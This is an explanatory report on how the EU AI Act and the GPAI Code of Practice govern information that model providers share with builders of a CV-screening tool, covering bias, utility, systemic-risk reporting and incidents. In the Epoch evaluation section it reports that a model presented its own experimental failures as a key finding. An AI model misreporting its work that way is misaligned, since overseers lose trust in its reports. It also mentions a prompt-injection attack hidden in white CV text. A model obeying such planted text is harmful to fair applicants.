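They do not expect model providers to remove all bias. A model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house. This is a position paper without an experiment. However, its view that researchers know little about how development decisions affect later uses fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that training data has erratic effects.

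Under the Code's documentation form, only authorities receive the AI company's description of how it looked for biases in its data. The description would help the software company mainly by showing what the AI company did not check, though it would not show how biased the finished model is. If the AI company looked only for gender stereotypes in English text, the software company should concentrate its own tests on other languages and on characteristics such as age and ethnic origin. Without the description, it has to spread its tests more thinly or guess. The form also has no field for results by group or language, which is a greater loss because those results would show which problems the AI company had found.

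Model providers can object that bias scores without a context mislead, and the experiments support this. A software company that chose the model with the lowest stereotype score might end up with a tool that is no fairer, and might skip its own tests because the score looked reassuring. But this is a reason to describe the test and its limits alongside the score. The objection is much weaker when the test resembles the customer's use, and weakest for language coverage. A model that often misreads dates in Polish documents will very probably misread them in Polish CVs, because both tasks rely on the same ability.

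Providers can also object that disclosure may expose data. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold totals than test documents, but figures for a very small group could still reveal facts about individuals. Providers can avoid this by combining groups that are too small to report safely. Raman and colleagues argue that useful reporting does not require providers to expose proprietary details. They also say that general correlations between a model's behaviour and group characteristics help in deciding where to look for problems, even when their effect in a particular use is uncertain.

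The AI company should therefore disclose which groups and languages it tested, on what tasks and with how many cases, what differences it found, and what it did not test. If it does not, the software company can ask for this information under Measure 1.2 of the Code and cite its own duty to examine bias under Article 10.

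## Information needed to judge utility, with a recruitment example

No provision requires a model provider to show that its model is useful for a given purpose. Article 53 covers what a model can and cannot do, which helps a customer predict errors. The provider never sees much of what determines whether the model makes a recruiter's work better or cheaper, so the companies that build and use the recruitment tool have to find out for themselves.

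The software company receives information on uses, suitable types of system and technical requirements under the Code's documentation form, and this helps a little. The company can use it to rule out a model that the provider bars from hiring decisions or that would not run on the company's servers. But a provider can list "decision support systems" as a suitable type without having tested one, so these entries are not evidence that a model is worth using.

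### Intended purpose and risk management under Article 9

The entries on uses matter more for risk management. Article 9 requires the software company to manage the CV-screening tool's risks throughout its lifecycle, starting from the intended purpose, which the company sets itself. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool for that purpose. It must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, take measures against all these risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the tool against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the purpose. After release, it must take account of what it learns from monitoring the tool.

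Suppose the AI company lists document analysis as an intended use and ranking people as a restricted one. The software company can use the model to extract employment dates from CVs. If it also uses the model to score applicants, it may breach the AI company's terms, and it can hardly argue later that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. The software company should ask why ranking is restricted. The AI company may have found that the model scores people inconsistently, which belongs in the risk assessment, or its lawyers may just have wanted to avoid the high-risk rules.

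If the entries don't mention recruitment, the software company cannot treat the omission as approval. Punzi and colleagues argue that model providers should state clearly whether, and under what conditions, their model suits a high-risk use. A provider that has never tested its model for hiring can tell customers so, even though it cannot reasonably be expected to vouch for every use they think of.

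The AI company can contribute less information about misuse. For example, the software company's instructions may say that the score is a guide to which applications to read first, but a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon may reject everyone who scores below 70. This risk comes from how the tool presents its scores and how much time recruiters have, which the AI company doesn't know.

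A tool would do little harm if staff always discarded its output, so it could pass the Article 9 assessment and still be a waste of money.

### When a drafting tool saves time

Suppose the employer also buys a tool that drafts letters to applicants. The tool saves 6 minutes of writing per letter, and checking the draft takes 2 minutes. A serious error that reaches an applicant, such as an invitation sent to the wrong person, takes 60 minutes to correct. The net gain per letter in minutes is 6 − 2 − 60 × the rate of serious errors. At an error rate of 3%, the employer gains 2.2 minutes per letter, or about 37 hours over 1,000 letters. At 8%, it loses 0.8 minutes per letter, or about 13 hours over 1,000 letters. It breaks even at about 6.7%.

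The error rate in this calculation is the share of letters sent with a serious error, so it depends on the staff as well as the model. If the model makes a serious error in 10% of its drafts and staff catch 70% of those errors, 3% of letters are sent with one, and the model saves time overall. In a busier office where staff catch only 20%, the rate is 8%, and using the same model wastes time. An employer with good templates might save only 3 minutes of writing per letter instead of 6, and it would lose 0.8 minutes per letter even at the 3% rate.

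| Input | Value in the example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time saved | 6 minutes | Only the employer can measure it |
| Checking time | 2 minutes | Only the employer can measure it |
| Cost of a serious error | 60 minutes | Only the employer can measure it |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 70% or 20% | Only the employer can measure it |
| Share of drafts with a serious error | 10% | The AI company for documents it has tested, and the software company for its tool |
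| Price per letter | Not included | The software company, whose costs include the AI company's fees |

If an hour of staff time costs €30, the gain of 2.2 minutes per letter is worth €1.10, so the tool saves money only if it costs less than that per letter. At an error rate of 8%, even a free tool would lose money.

The employer should check the provider's error rate on its own letters, and a small trial is not enough. If a trial finds three serious errors in 100 letters, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 8.5%, a range that includes the break-even point. Twelve errors in 400 letters would narrow the range to between about 1.6% and 5.2%, and the employer could then be fairly confident that the tool saves time.

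To measure the time saved, the employer can decide at random which letters staff write with the tool. If staff choose, they may use it mainly for easy letters, which would make it look faster than it is. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by an organisation that evaluates AI models, used random assignment to compare two models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured what people achieve with a model, which a test of the model alone cannot show. But the figure applies to one programming task, and an employer would need a group working without AI, which the pilot did not have.

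A screening tool's errors are harder to count. An applicant who receives the wrong letter will probably complain, but an employer rarely learns that it rejected the best candidate. The employer can have recruiters read a random sample of the low-ranked applications and count how many of those applicants they would have invited. Even then, its calculation leaves out part of the harm, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses the chance of a job, while the employer may hire somebody just as good and lose nothing. Under Article 9, the software company has to consider that harm no matter how much time the tool saves.

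### Similar benchmark scores, different usefulness

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such a trial, even for comparing models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, which Epoch graded by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

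Epoch had run an earlier round with a similar aim in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, with one attempt at each task and no human help. The score was the share of the grading criteria that the output met, and 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

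Output that meets 65% of the criteria does not necessarily save 65% of the work. GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 65% in October, ran an experiment that gave the tested models too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the output for every task if an employee had submitted it. How much time such output saves depends on how quickly someone finds the mistakes, and an experienced researcher would probably find the one in this experiment sooner than a new colleague would.

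The scores probably understate how much of Epoch's work models can do. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out solved tasks lowers every model's average, but it does not explain the 17-point gap in November, because both models took the same test.

The two models ranked in the opposite order on a different set of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering. They describe Fable 5.2 as smart but too expensive for many tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee likewise found that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's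 index but three points lower on the software engineering part.

Neither Epoch's tasks nor the 11 fields include recruitment, so the software company cannot tell from these results which model would suit its tool better. Both models belong on its shortlist, and a trial on past job openings would be better evidence than either ranking. Recruiters, rather than a model, should judge the trial's results, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

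### How Punzi and colleagues made the recruitment toolkit

The software company can use the same trial to collect evidence for the high-risk rules. The HR-RAI checklist by Punzi and colleagues can guide this work. University researchers wrote it with software developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo in Turin, where six of the authors work.

The group first agreed on terms and a scenario, a recruitment tool that uses another company's model to parse CVs and score applicants. It then split Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, into separate requirements. For each requirement, it wrote one to 22 questions, which researchers and bank staff revised together. Finally, it compared the evidence a builder would need with the information a model provider has to share. Developers answer the questions with documents such as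 test reports, which the compliance team uses to check that the tool meets every requirement.

The bank's involvement makes the questions practical. For example, one is about which languages the tool supports and how the company checked any translations. But in the scenario, the company only writes prompts for a finished model, so the questions on Article 10 cover test data but not training data. A company that fine-tunes its model would need more questions. Job applicants and civil society groups did not take part, and Punzi and colleagues want to include them in future.

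Some of the questions on Annex IV are close to being questions about utility. One is which business goals the tool optimises for, such as cost or the time it takes to fill a post, and how the company made sure these goals do not conflict with fundamental rights. Others are whether the company compared the general-purpose model with alternatives, what data it used for the comparison, and which results supported its choice.

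Weighted keyword matching is a sensible alternative to include. It is easier to inspect but largely misses meaning, so it might treat "programmer" and "software developer" as unrelated. If the language model finds only a few more suitable applicants than keyword matching does, the improvement may not justify the cost and the loss of transparency. Annex IV requires the software company to document its main design choices and the reasons for them.

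### Finding the evidence for a candidate's score

Punzi and colleagues illustrate the toolkit with candidate scoring, using one question for each of Articles 9 to 15. The table matches shortened versions of these questions to the sources available to a software company that uses a closed model, accessible only through an API. A dash means that the source adds little or that there is no particular gap.

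| Question about the score | Form item | Further request | Local testing | No available source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: Which known risks to applicants' rights arise in intended use? | Intended or restricted uses | Known biases when the model assesses people | Scores for CVs that differ in one trait | – |
| Article 10: Which features of a CV does the company assume predict job performance? | – | – | Change in the score without each feature | Whether those features predict performance in the job |
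| Article 11 and Annex IV: What should the score measure, and can the company see the whole computation? | Architecture, in about 20 words | What the provider designed the model to optimise for | Agreement with experienced recruiters | How the model arrives at a score |
| Article 12: Which patterns in the output are warning signs? | – | Known failure patterns | Normal range of scores, from logs | – |
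| Article 13: Do the instructions cover the limits of the input and test data? | Input types and maximum size | Languages and kinds of document the provider tested | Coverage of the company's own test CVs | – |
| Article 14: What helps recruiters interpret a score? | – | – | Whether recruiters notice wrong scores | The model's actual reasons for a score |
| Article 15: Could another company's system cause errors in the tool? | Model versions | Problems known from past updates | Comparison of old and new versions | – |

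The form helps with four of the seven questions but does not fully answer any of them, while local testing helps with all seven. These are only seven of the toolkit's 488 questions, so the proportions may differ across the whole set. For five of the seven, the software company can use the Code's procedure for further requests to ask the AI company for information, mostly about tests the AI company has run and failures it knows of.

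The gap under Article 10 would remain even if the AI company disclosed everything. Suppose the software company removes the university's name from each CV and the average score falls by eight points. This shows that the tool gives weight to the university, but not whether graduates of that university do the job better. To find out, employers would have to track how the people they hire perform, and they still wouldn't know how the people they rejected would have performed. The software company should therefore state its assumption that the university predicts job performance, and have recruiters with experience of the job review it.

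The same test gives recruiters part of what they need under Article 14. If removing a certificate lowers a score from 80 to 60, the recruiter can see that the certificate mattered and consider whether it should. The software company can also prompt the model to explain its score, but a plausible explanation does not prove what produced the score. A better test of human oversight is to place some wrong scores among the right ones and count how many the recruiters notice.

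For an open model, Punzi and colleagues list additional evidence for each of the seven questions. Some of it requires access to the model's internals. Feature-attribution methods, for example, can use that access to estimate how much each part of a CV contributed to a score. Even with access to the weights, however, the company can only estimate why the model produced a score. The list also includes benchmark results and periodic benchmark tests, but a company can run these tests on a closed model through its API. Open models therefore have an advantage, but a smaller one than the list suggests.

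The tool's design can matter as much as whether the model is open or closed. If the tool calculates the score by comparing lists of numbers, the software company knows the formula even if the model is closed, though it may not know what the numbers represent. But if the tool prompts a language model for a score from 0 to 100, there is no separate formula to inspect, even if the model is open.

### Comparison with a medical system

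In medicine, as in recruitment, a tool's legal treatment depends on its intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that a model used for hospital administration may trigger only the transparency duties of Article 50. A tool built on the same model becomes medical-device software if it gives clinical advice about a particular patient.

Medical-device law goes further than the AI Act on utility. The manufacturer, not the AI company that supplies the model, must show that a device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. No such rule applies to recruitment tools. A medical device that benefits patients can still take up more staff time at a particular hospital than it saves.

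The manufacturer depends on the AI company for much the same information as the maker of the CV-screening tool does. Khan and Saeed see a realistic possibility that some model providers, particularly those outside the EU, will not supply their documentation, which would leave the manufacturer with the full burden of compliance. They also warn that model updates can change how a clinical tool behaves. Their paper is a legal analysis with constructed examples, so it does not show how often either problem occurs.

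Hospitals have at least as much reason as employers to test locally. Algorithms for radiology and pathology typically become less accurate when the scanners, laboratories or patients differ from those in the training data, according to Khan and Saeed. A hospital also cannot measure the harm of every error in minutes lost. If a tool drafts letters to patients, a wrong appointment time may take one phone call to correct, but a wrong dose can injure somebody. The hospital should therefore decide how many dangerous errors it will tolerate before it calculates how much time the tool saves.

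## What providers of systemic-risk models report to the AI Office

Providers of the most capable models have to test them more thoroughly than Article 53 requires and report the results in detail to the AI Office. Companies that build on the models have no right to see these reports. If the CV-screening tool runs on a systemic-risk model, the AI Office may therefore hold test results that would help the software company, which has only the downstream items in the documentation form and the answers to its own requests.

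### How a model comes under the additional rules

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. According to the European Commission, the criteria for that decision include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, so a smaller model could qualify if a great many companies build on it.

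The presumption can apply to only one of two very similar models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need about 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold, even though the two models might be equally good at processing CVs.

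The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission long before release. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the additional rules apply. A provider whose model the Commission designated under the second route can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

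Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list helps the software company, which cannot learn from the documentation form how much computation the training took. If a model is not listed, the software company has to ask the AI company.

The Safety and Security chapter was written for about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement by its drafters published with the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025). The statement warns that hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years, and it calls for the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, for example by raising the threshold. This would let the AI Office concentrate on the models most likely to cause extreme harm, but it would also mean that detailed test reports exist for fewer of the models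 that downstream companies use.

### The duties in Article 55 and the extra documentation

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate its model using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

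A systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale across the value chain. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If a model misreads dates in two-column CVs, somebody could lose out on a job, but that error alone is unlikely to be a systemic risk.

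Section 2 of Annex XI, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds three items to the technical documentation that every model provider keeps for the authorities:

- a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations
- where applicable, a description of adversarial testing and of adaptations to the model, such as fine-tuning
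- where applicable, a description of how the software components of the system fit together.

The first item covers more than tests for systemic risks. If the AI company measured how accurately its model extracts information from documents, that result is covered too. The Code's Measure 10.1, which implements Section 2, is narrower. It requires a detailed description only of the evaluations that a signatory conducts under the Safety and Security chapter, and the documentation form has no field for evaluation results. A signatory could therefore comply fully with both chapters and leave its ordinary accuracy tests out of both sets of documents. That would be risky, because Article 53(1)(a) still requires evaluation results.

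Measure 10.1 also covers the model's architecture, the safety mitigations and, as far as the signatory knows, how the model is integrated into AI systems. The signatory keeps this documentation for at least ten years after the model's release and gives it to the AI Office on request.

### The Safety and Security Framework

The chapter's remaining measures apply only to its signatories. Meta and other non-signatories have the same duties under Article 55 but must show compliance by other means. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission.

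A signatory first writes a Framework that describes how it manages systemic risks across its models. The Framework defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. For each tier, the signatory describes the safeguards it would need and how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

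The Framework names who in the company is responsible for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing the work among those who oversee the risks, own them, monitor them and check that the company manages them properly.

The signatory must confirm the Framework internally within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The signatory reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, and earlier if it has reason to believe that the Framework no longer works or that staff are not following it.

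The software company would learn from the Framework how carefully the AI company makes release decisions. But the Framework describes procedures and contains few facts about how a particular model performs.

### What the Model Report contains

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, develops scenarios for each, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. The Model Report documents this process, the reasons for the decision, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

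The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the signatory describes the tasks, the scoring and how it got the model to perform at its best, and compares the scores across versions and, where possible, with human scores. This covers much of what the software company would want in a usable test report on date extraction. The Code also requires the evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, and its glossary gives examples of how to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data.

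The signatory adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples show what the model's answers look like but little about how often they are wrong. A model that fails in 10% of cases has a 59% chance of producing five samples with no failures.

Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well. The signatory can skip this step if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The signatory includes any available reports by external evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

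Other parts of the report describe the model's training, its expected uses, the differences between its versions, and its safety and security measures. The signatory also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized providers may give less detail.

### Deadlines, updates and checks

If the AI company releases its model on Monday, 1 March 2027, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report by that day. The Office may accept the report up to 15 business days later, by 22 March, if it considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still submit an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model and any information on material changes in the wider risk landscape.

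The company must update the report if its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed. Each update includes a changelog.

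The software company has no express right to a similar changelog. The AI Office may not hear about every change in how the model processes CVs either, because less accurate date extraction, for example, will rarely affect the justification for accepting systemic risks.

The AI Office can also check a provider's results. Since 2025 it has discussed risk assessments with providers in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand access to a model to run its own evaluations. Under the Commission's implementing rules of 2026, this can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record its tests. A software company that uses the model through an API sees only the model's answers and has no right to learn what the AI Office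 found.

### The two duties compared

The table compares the information duty towards downstream providers with systemic-risk reporting under the Code.

| | Information for downstream providers | Systemic-risk reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Article 55 and Annex XI, Section 2 |
| Models covered | All general-purpose AI models except exempt open-source ones | Systemic-risk models only, including open-source ones |
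| Purpose | To help companies understand and integrate the model and comply with the Act | To show that the provider keeps systemic risks acceptable |
| Content | Uses, technical requirements and a short description of the data, with more on capabilities and limitations on request | Evaluation methods and results, risk estimates, mitigations and reasons for release |
| Recipient | Companies that integrate the model or intend to | AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary |
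| Timing | From release, with answers to further requests normally within 14 days | Model Report by release or up to 15 business days later, updates within five business days of confirmation |
| Confidentiality | The provider may protect trade secrets | The AI Office gets the Framework and the Model Report in full but must keep them confidential |

The AI company can withhold trade secrets from the software company, but it can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires this. In return, Article 78 obliges the AI Office to protect what it receives.

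### Evidence that would serve both purposes

The Code lists capabilities, tendencies and other factors that can lead to systemic risks. Several also matter to people who make ordinary products.

| Evidence about the model | Why it can matter for systemic risk | What it could tell the maker of a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to process images and use tools | Can help automate cyberattacks | Whether the model can read scanned CVs and search a database |
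| Unreliable performance and invented answers | Can cause accidents in critical systems | How often the model invents a missing date |
| Discriminatory bias | Can spread unequal treatment through many systems | Whether equally qualified applicants get different scores |
| Poor alignment with people's intentions | Can contribute to a loss of control | Whether an agent might contact applicants without permission |

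A provider must consider these factors when it identifies risks, but it does not have to test each one separately. If it concludes that unreliable answers do not contribute to any systemic risk, the Model Report may contain no figures on them. If the provider does test for unreliable answers, it sends the detailed results to the AI Office. Unless the software company asks for more, it can expect at most a published summary.

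### How discrimination lost its place on the main list

What a provider reports about discrimination depends especially on how it identifies risks, because the status of discrimination changed while the Code was being drafted. The table shows that status from the first draft to the final text.

| Version | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six types of systemic risk |
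| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that every signatory had to assess, with bias also listed as a source of risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of optional risks |
| Final text, July 2025 | An example of a risk to consider, with bias still listed as a source of risk |

According to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft covered "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities or societies". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights organisation, argued that "large-scale" could lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, even though protecting minorities is the core purpose of the right to non-discrimination. It also found "illegal" too narrow, partly because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to the technology.

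The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept both words and added examples that closely fit the CV-screening tool, including the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the use of models to build applications, which could transfer discriminatory patterns "to many downstream systems". The risk covered a model's own tendencies but not deliberate misuse. When choosing risks for this list, the drafters considered, among other things, whether providers could assess them at the level of the model, so they evidently thought at the time that discrimination was at least a reasonable candidate.

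The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes this to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk counts as systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it. CDT points out that recital 110 expressly mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

The final text requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination appears only among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list other possible risks. The final text drops the words "large-scale" and "illegal", as CDT wanted, but it also drops the duty to assess discrimination in every case. Scale remains a problem because it is part of the Act's definition of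 systemic risk. For example, a model that treats Maltese speakers badly could harm many of them without having a significant impact on the EU market.

### What this means for evidence on equity

A provider has a fairly good argument for leaving discrimination out of its detailed assessment. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but experiments by Yahia and colleagues show that small models are biased too. The provider can therefore argue that bias has little to do with the capabilities that set its model apart from smaller ones.

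The argument does not work in every case. More capable models can be used for more consequential decisions, and if hundreds of employers use the same model, its bias can affect applicants across the EU. The Act's definition of systemic risk also expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, though a press release cannot change what the Code requires. A provider would therefore have a weak case for excluding discrimination without looking at how customers use its model.

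The Model Report must describe how the provider identified risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The AI Office can then see whether the provider considered discrimination and challenge a poor reason for leaving it out. But if the provider reasonably concludes that the risk of discrimination is not systemic, the Safety and Security chapter doesn't require it to measure results by group or language.

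Even under the second draft, those results would have gone to the AI Office rather than the software company. But the tests would have been run, so the software company could have requested the relevant results under Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter. The final text leaves the software company more dependent on tests that the AI company chooses to run for other reasons. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar weakness in the Act itself, which they think does not adequately address whether AI agents make fair decisions.

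### Whether providers should share these evaluations downstream

If the AI company shared the weaknesses it had found in its model, companies building on that model could avoid duplicating the work. Otherwise, 50 companies building hiring tools on the same model may each spend weeks looking for the same weaknesses. They would still have to test their own tools, but they could concentrate on what is specific to recruitment.

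The evidence would often be better than a small company could produce. The Code requires qualified evaluation teams with enough computing power, and suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, these teams get access that API customers usually lack, both to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought (the written reasoning the model produces before answering).

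The AI company could benefit as well, because it has to test the model under conditions that match its expected use, and the software company knows how people use the CV-screening tool. One of the chapter's recitals recognises the importance of cooperation with downstream providers and mentions agreements to share information. The two companies could base an exchange on this recital, although it concerns information relevant to systemic risks and does not commit signatories to making such agreements.

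The clearest reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. A full account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen could serve as instructions. Article 53 covers any company that intends to integrate a model, so an attacker could pose as a customer to obtain it. Test details for biological and chemical risks and for most cyberattacks should therefore stay with the AI Office and qualified evaluators.

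This objection is much weaker for other results. An applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. The software company needs to know how often such attacks succeed, and the AI company can share that rate without publishing the wording that worked best. Reporting how often the model invents dates does not help an attacker.

Providers can also cite trade secrets as a reason not to share the Model Report, which contains obvious ones, such as plans for the next six months. They can remove these, along with any secret test questions, and still share the model's error rates.

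A more serious difficulty is that many of the tests would not help the software company even if it could read them. Evaluators looking for extreme harms try to find the most a model can do, for instance by giving it extra tools or fine-tuning it. If the model then breaks into a test network in one of ten attempts, they have found a dangerous capability, but a software company would consider a product with that success rate unreliable. The raw results may be useful to both, but a summary such as "the model can do this" is useful only for assessing extreme harms.

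A finding that a model's systemic risks are acceptable does not mean that the model is suitable for use in hiring, but an employer who sees the finding quoted in a sales brochure could easily think it does.

These objections justify sharing selected results rather than whole reports. The AI company should give the software company its findings on reliability, invented answers, bias and differences between versions, along with the settings it used, but withhold dangerous details. It needs no new right to share these findings, because the confidentiality rules in Articles 55 and 78 protect information that others obtain from the AI company and do not stop it from disclosing its own results. If the software company needs a result to understand a relevant limitation, the AI company cannot refuse a request under Measure 1.2 merely because that result is also in its Model Report.

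### Models below the threshold

These reporting duties do not apply to providers of general-purpose AI models that are not classified as having systemic risk. Those providers do not have to write a Framework or Model Report, commission external evaluators, or prepare the documentation in Section 2 of Annex XI. A software company that builds on such a model relies on the information its provider must share under Article 53 and on its own tests. If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the company relies mainly on published information.

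This difference makes sense for extreme harms, because a weak model is less likely to help somebody design a weapon. It makes less sense for a hiring tool, since a smaller model may well invent more dates or have been trained on less Polish text than a larger one, yet its provider has fewer duties to test it. The CV-screening tool falls under the same high-risk rules whichever model it uses, so the software company that saves money on the model may have to spend more on testing.

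If the provider has signed the Transparency chapter and the model is not exempt, the software company can still request evaluation results under Measure 1.2. But the provider has probably tested the model only on a few general benchmarks.

### What published summaries and system cards can add

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. Signatories remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards.

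A summary could meet these conditions and still be nearly useless to the software company. It might state that the provider tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, found the risk acceptable and blocks certain requests. Knowing about the blocking may be of some use, because a filter can also block harmless requests. A company recruiting security experts, for example, should check whether the model refuses to process CVs that mention hacking.

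Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model they can treat as similarly safe or safer. A model qualifies if the signatory expects no materially different risk scenarios, the model scores no higher than an already assessed one on suitable benchmarks, and no known difference materially increases the risk. A cheaper, less capable version of a leading model might qualify. The AI Office still gets a Model Report, but a software company that uses the cheaper version to process CVs may find nothing published about the model's systemic-risk assessment.

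Providers may also publish system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities, tests and risks when it is released. The Code does not require them in addition to the summaries, so the provider decides what to include. A card can be much more useful than the required summary if it covers languages, invented answers or bias. If it omits these topics, the software company cannot tell whether the provider ran no tests or withheld results it disliked.

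Downstream companies may also learn about a model from external evaluators. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to a systemic-risk model after release, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Evaluators who follow the agreed rules may publish their findings, and the provider normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The findings will probably concern systemic risks, but they give downstream companies some evidence that the provider did not select.

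Published documents can therefore help the software company rule out an unsuitable model and decide what to test. The Code does not require published results by group, so the documents are a poor basis for judging equity. They can also hardly show whether the tool saves recruiters time. They may be most useful for making requests more precise. If a system card gives one accuracy figure for "European languages", the software company can ask the AI company for the Polish result, the number of documents tested and the exact model version.

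## How incidents found by deployers reach model providers and regulators

Some of a model's faults appear only when people use the products built on it. An employer may be the first to notice that its CV-screening tool has started rejecting the wrong applicants, yet have no contract with the model's provider. The Act provides two routes for reporting such problems. In the first, the deployer informs the system's provider, which reports to a national authority. In the second, the provider of a systemic-risk model reports to the AI Office. No article expressly requires anyone on the first route to inform the model provider.

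### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
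- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlawful discrimination can fall under the third kind, so a hiring tool can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

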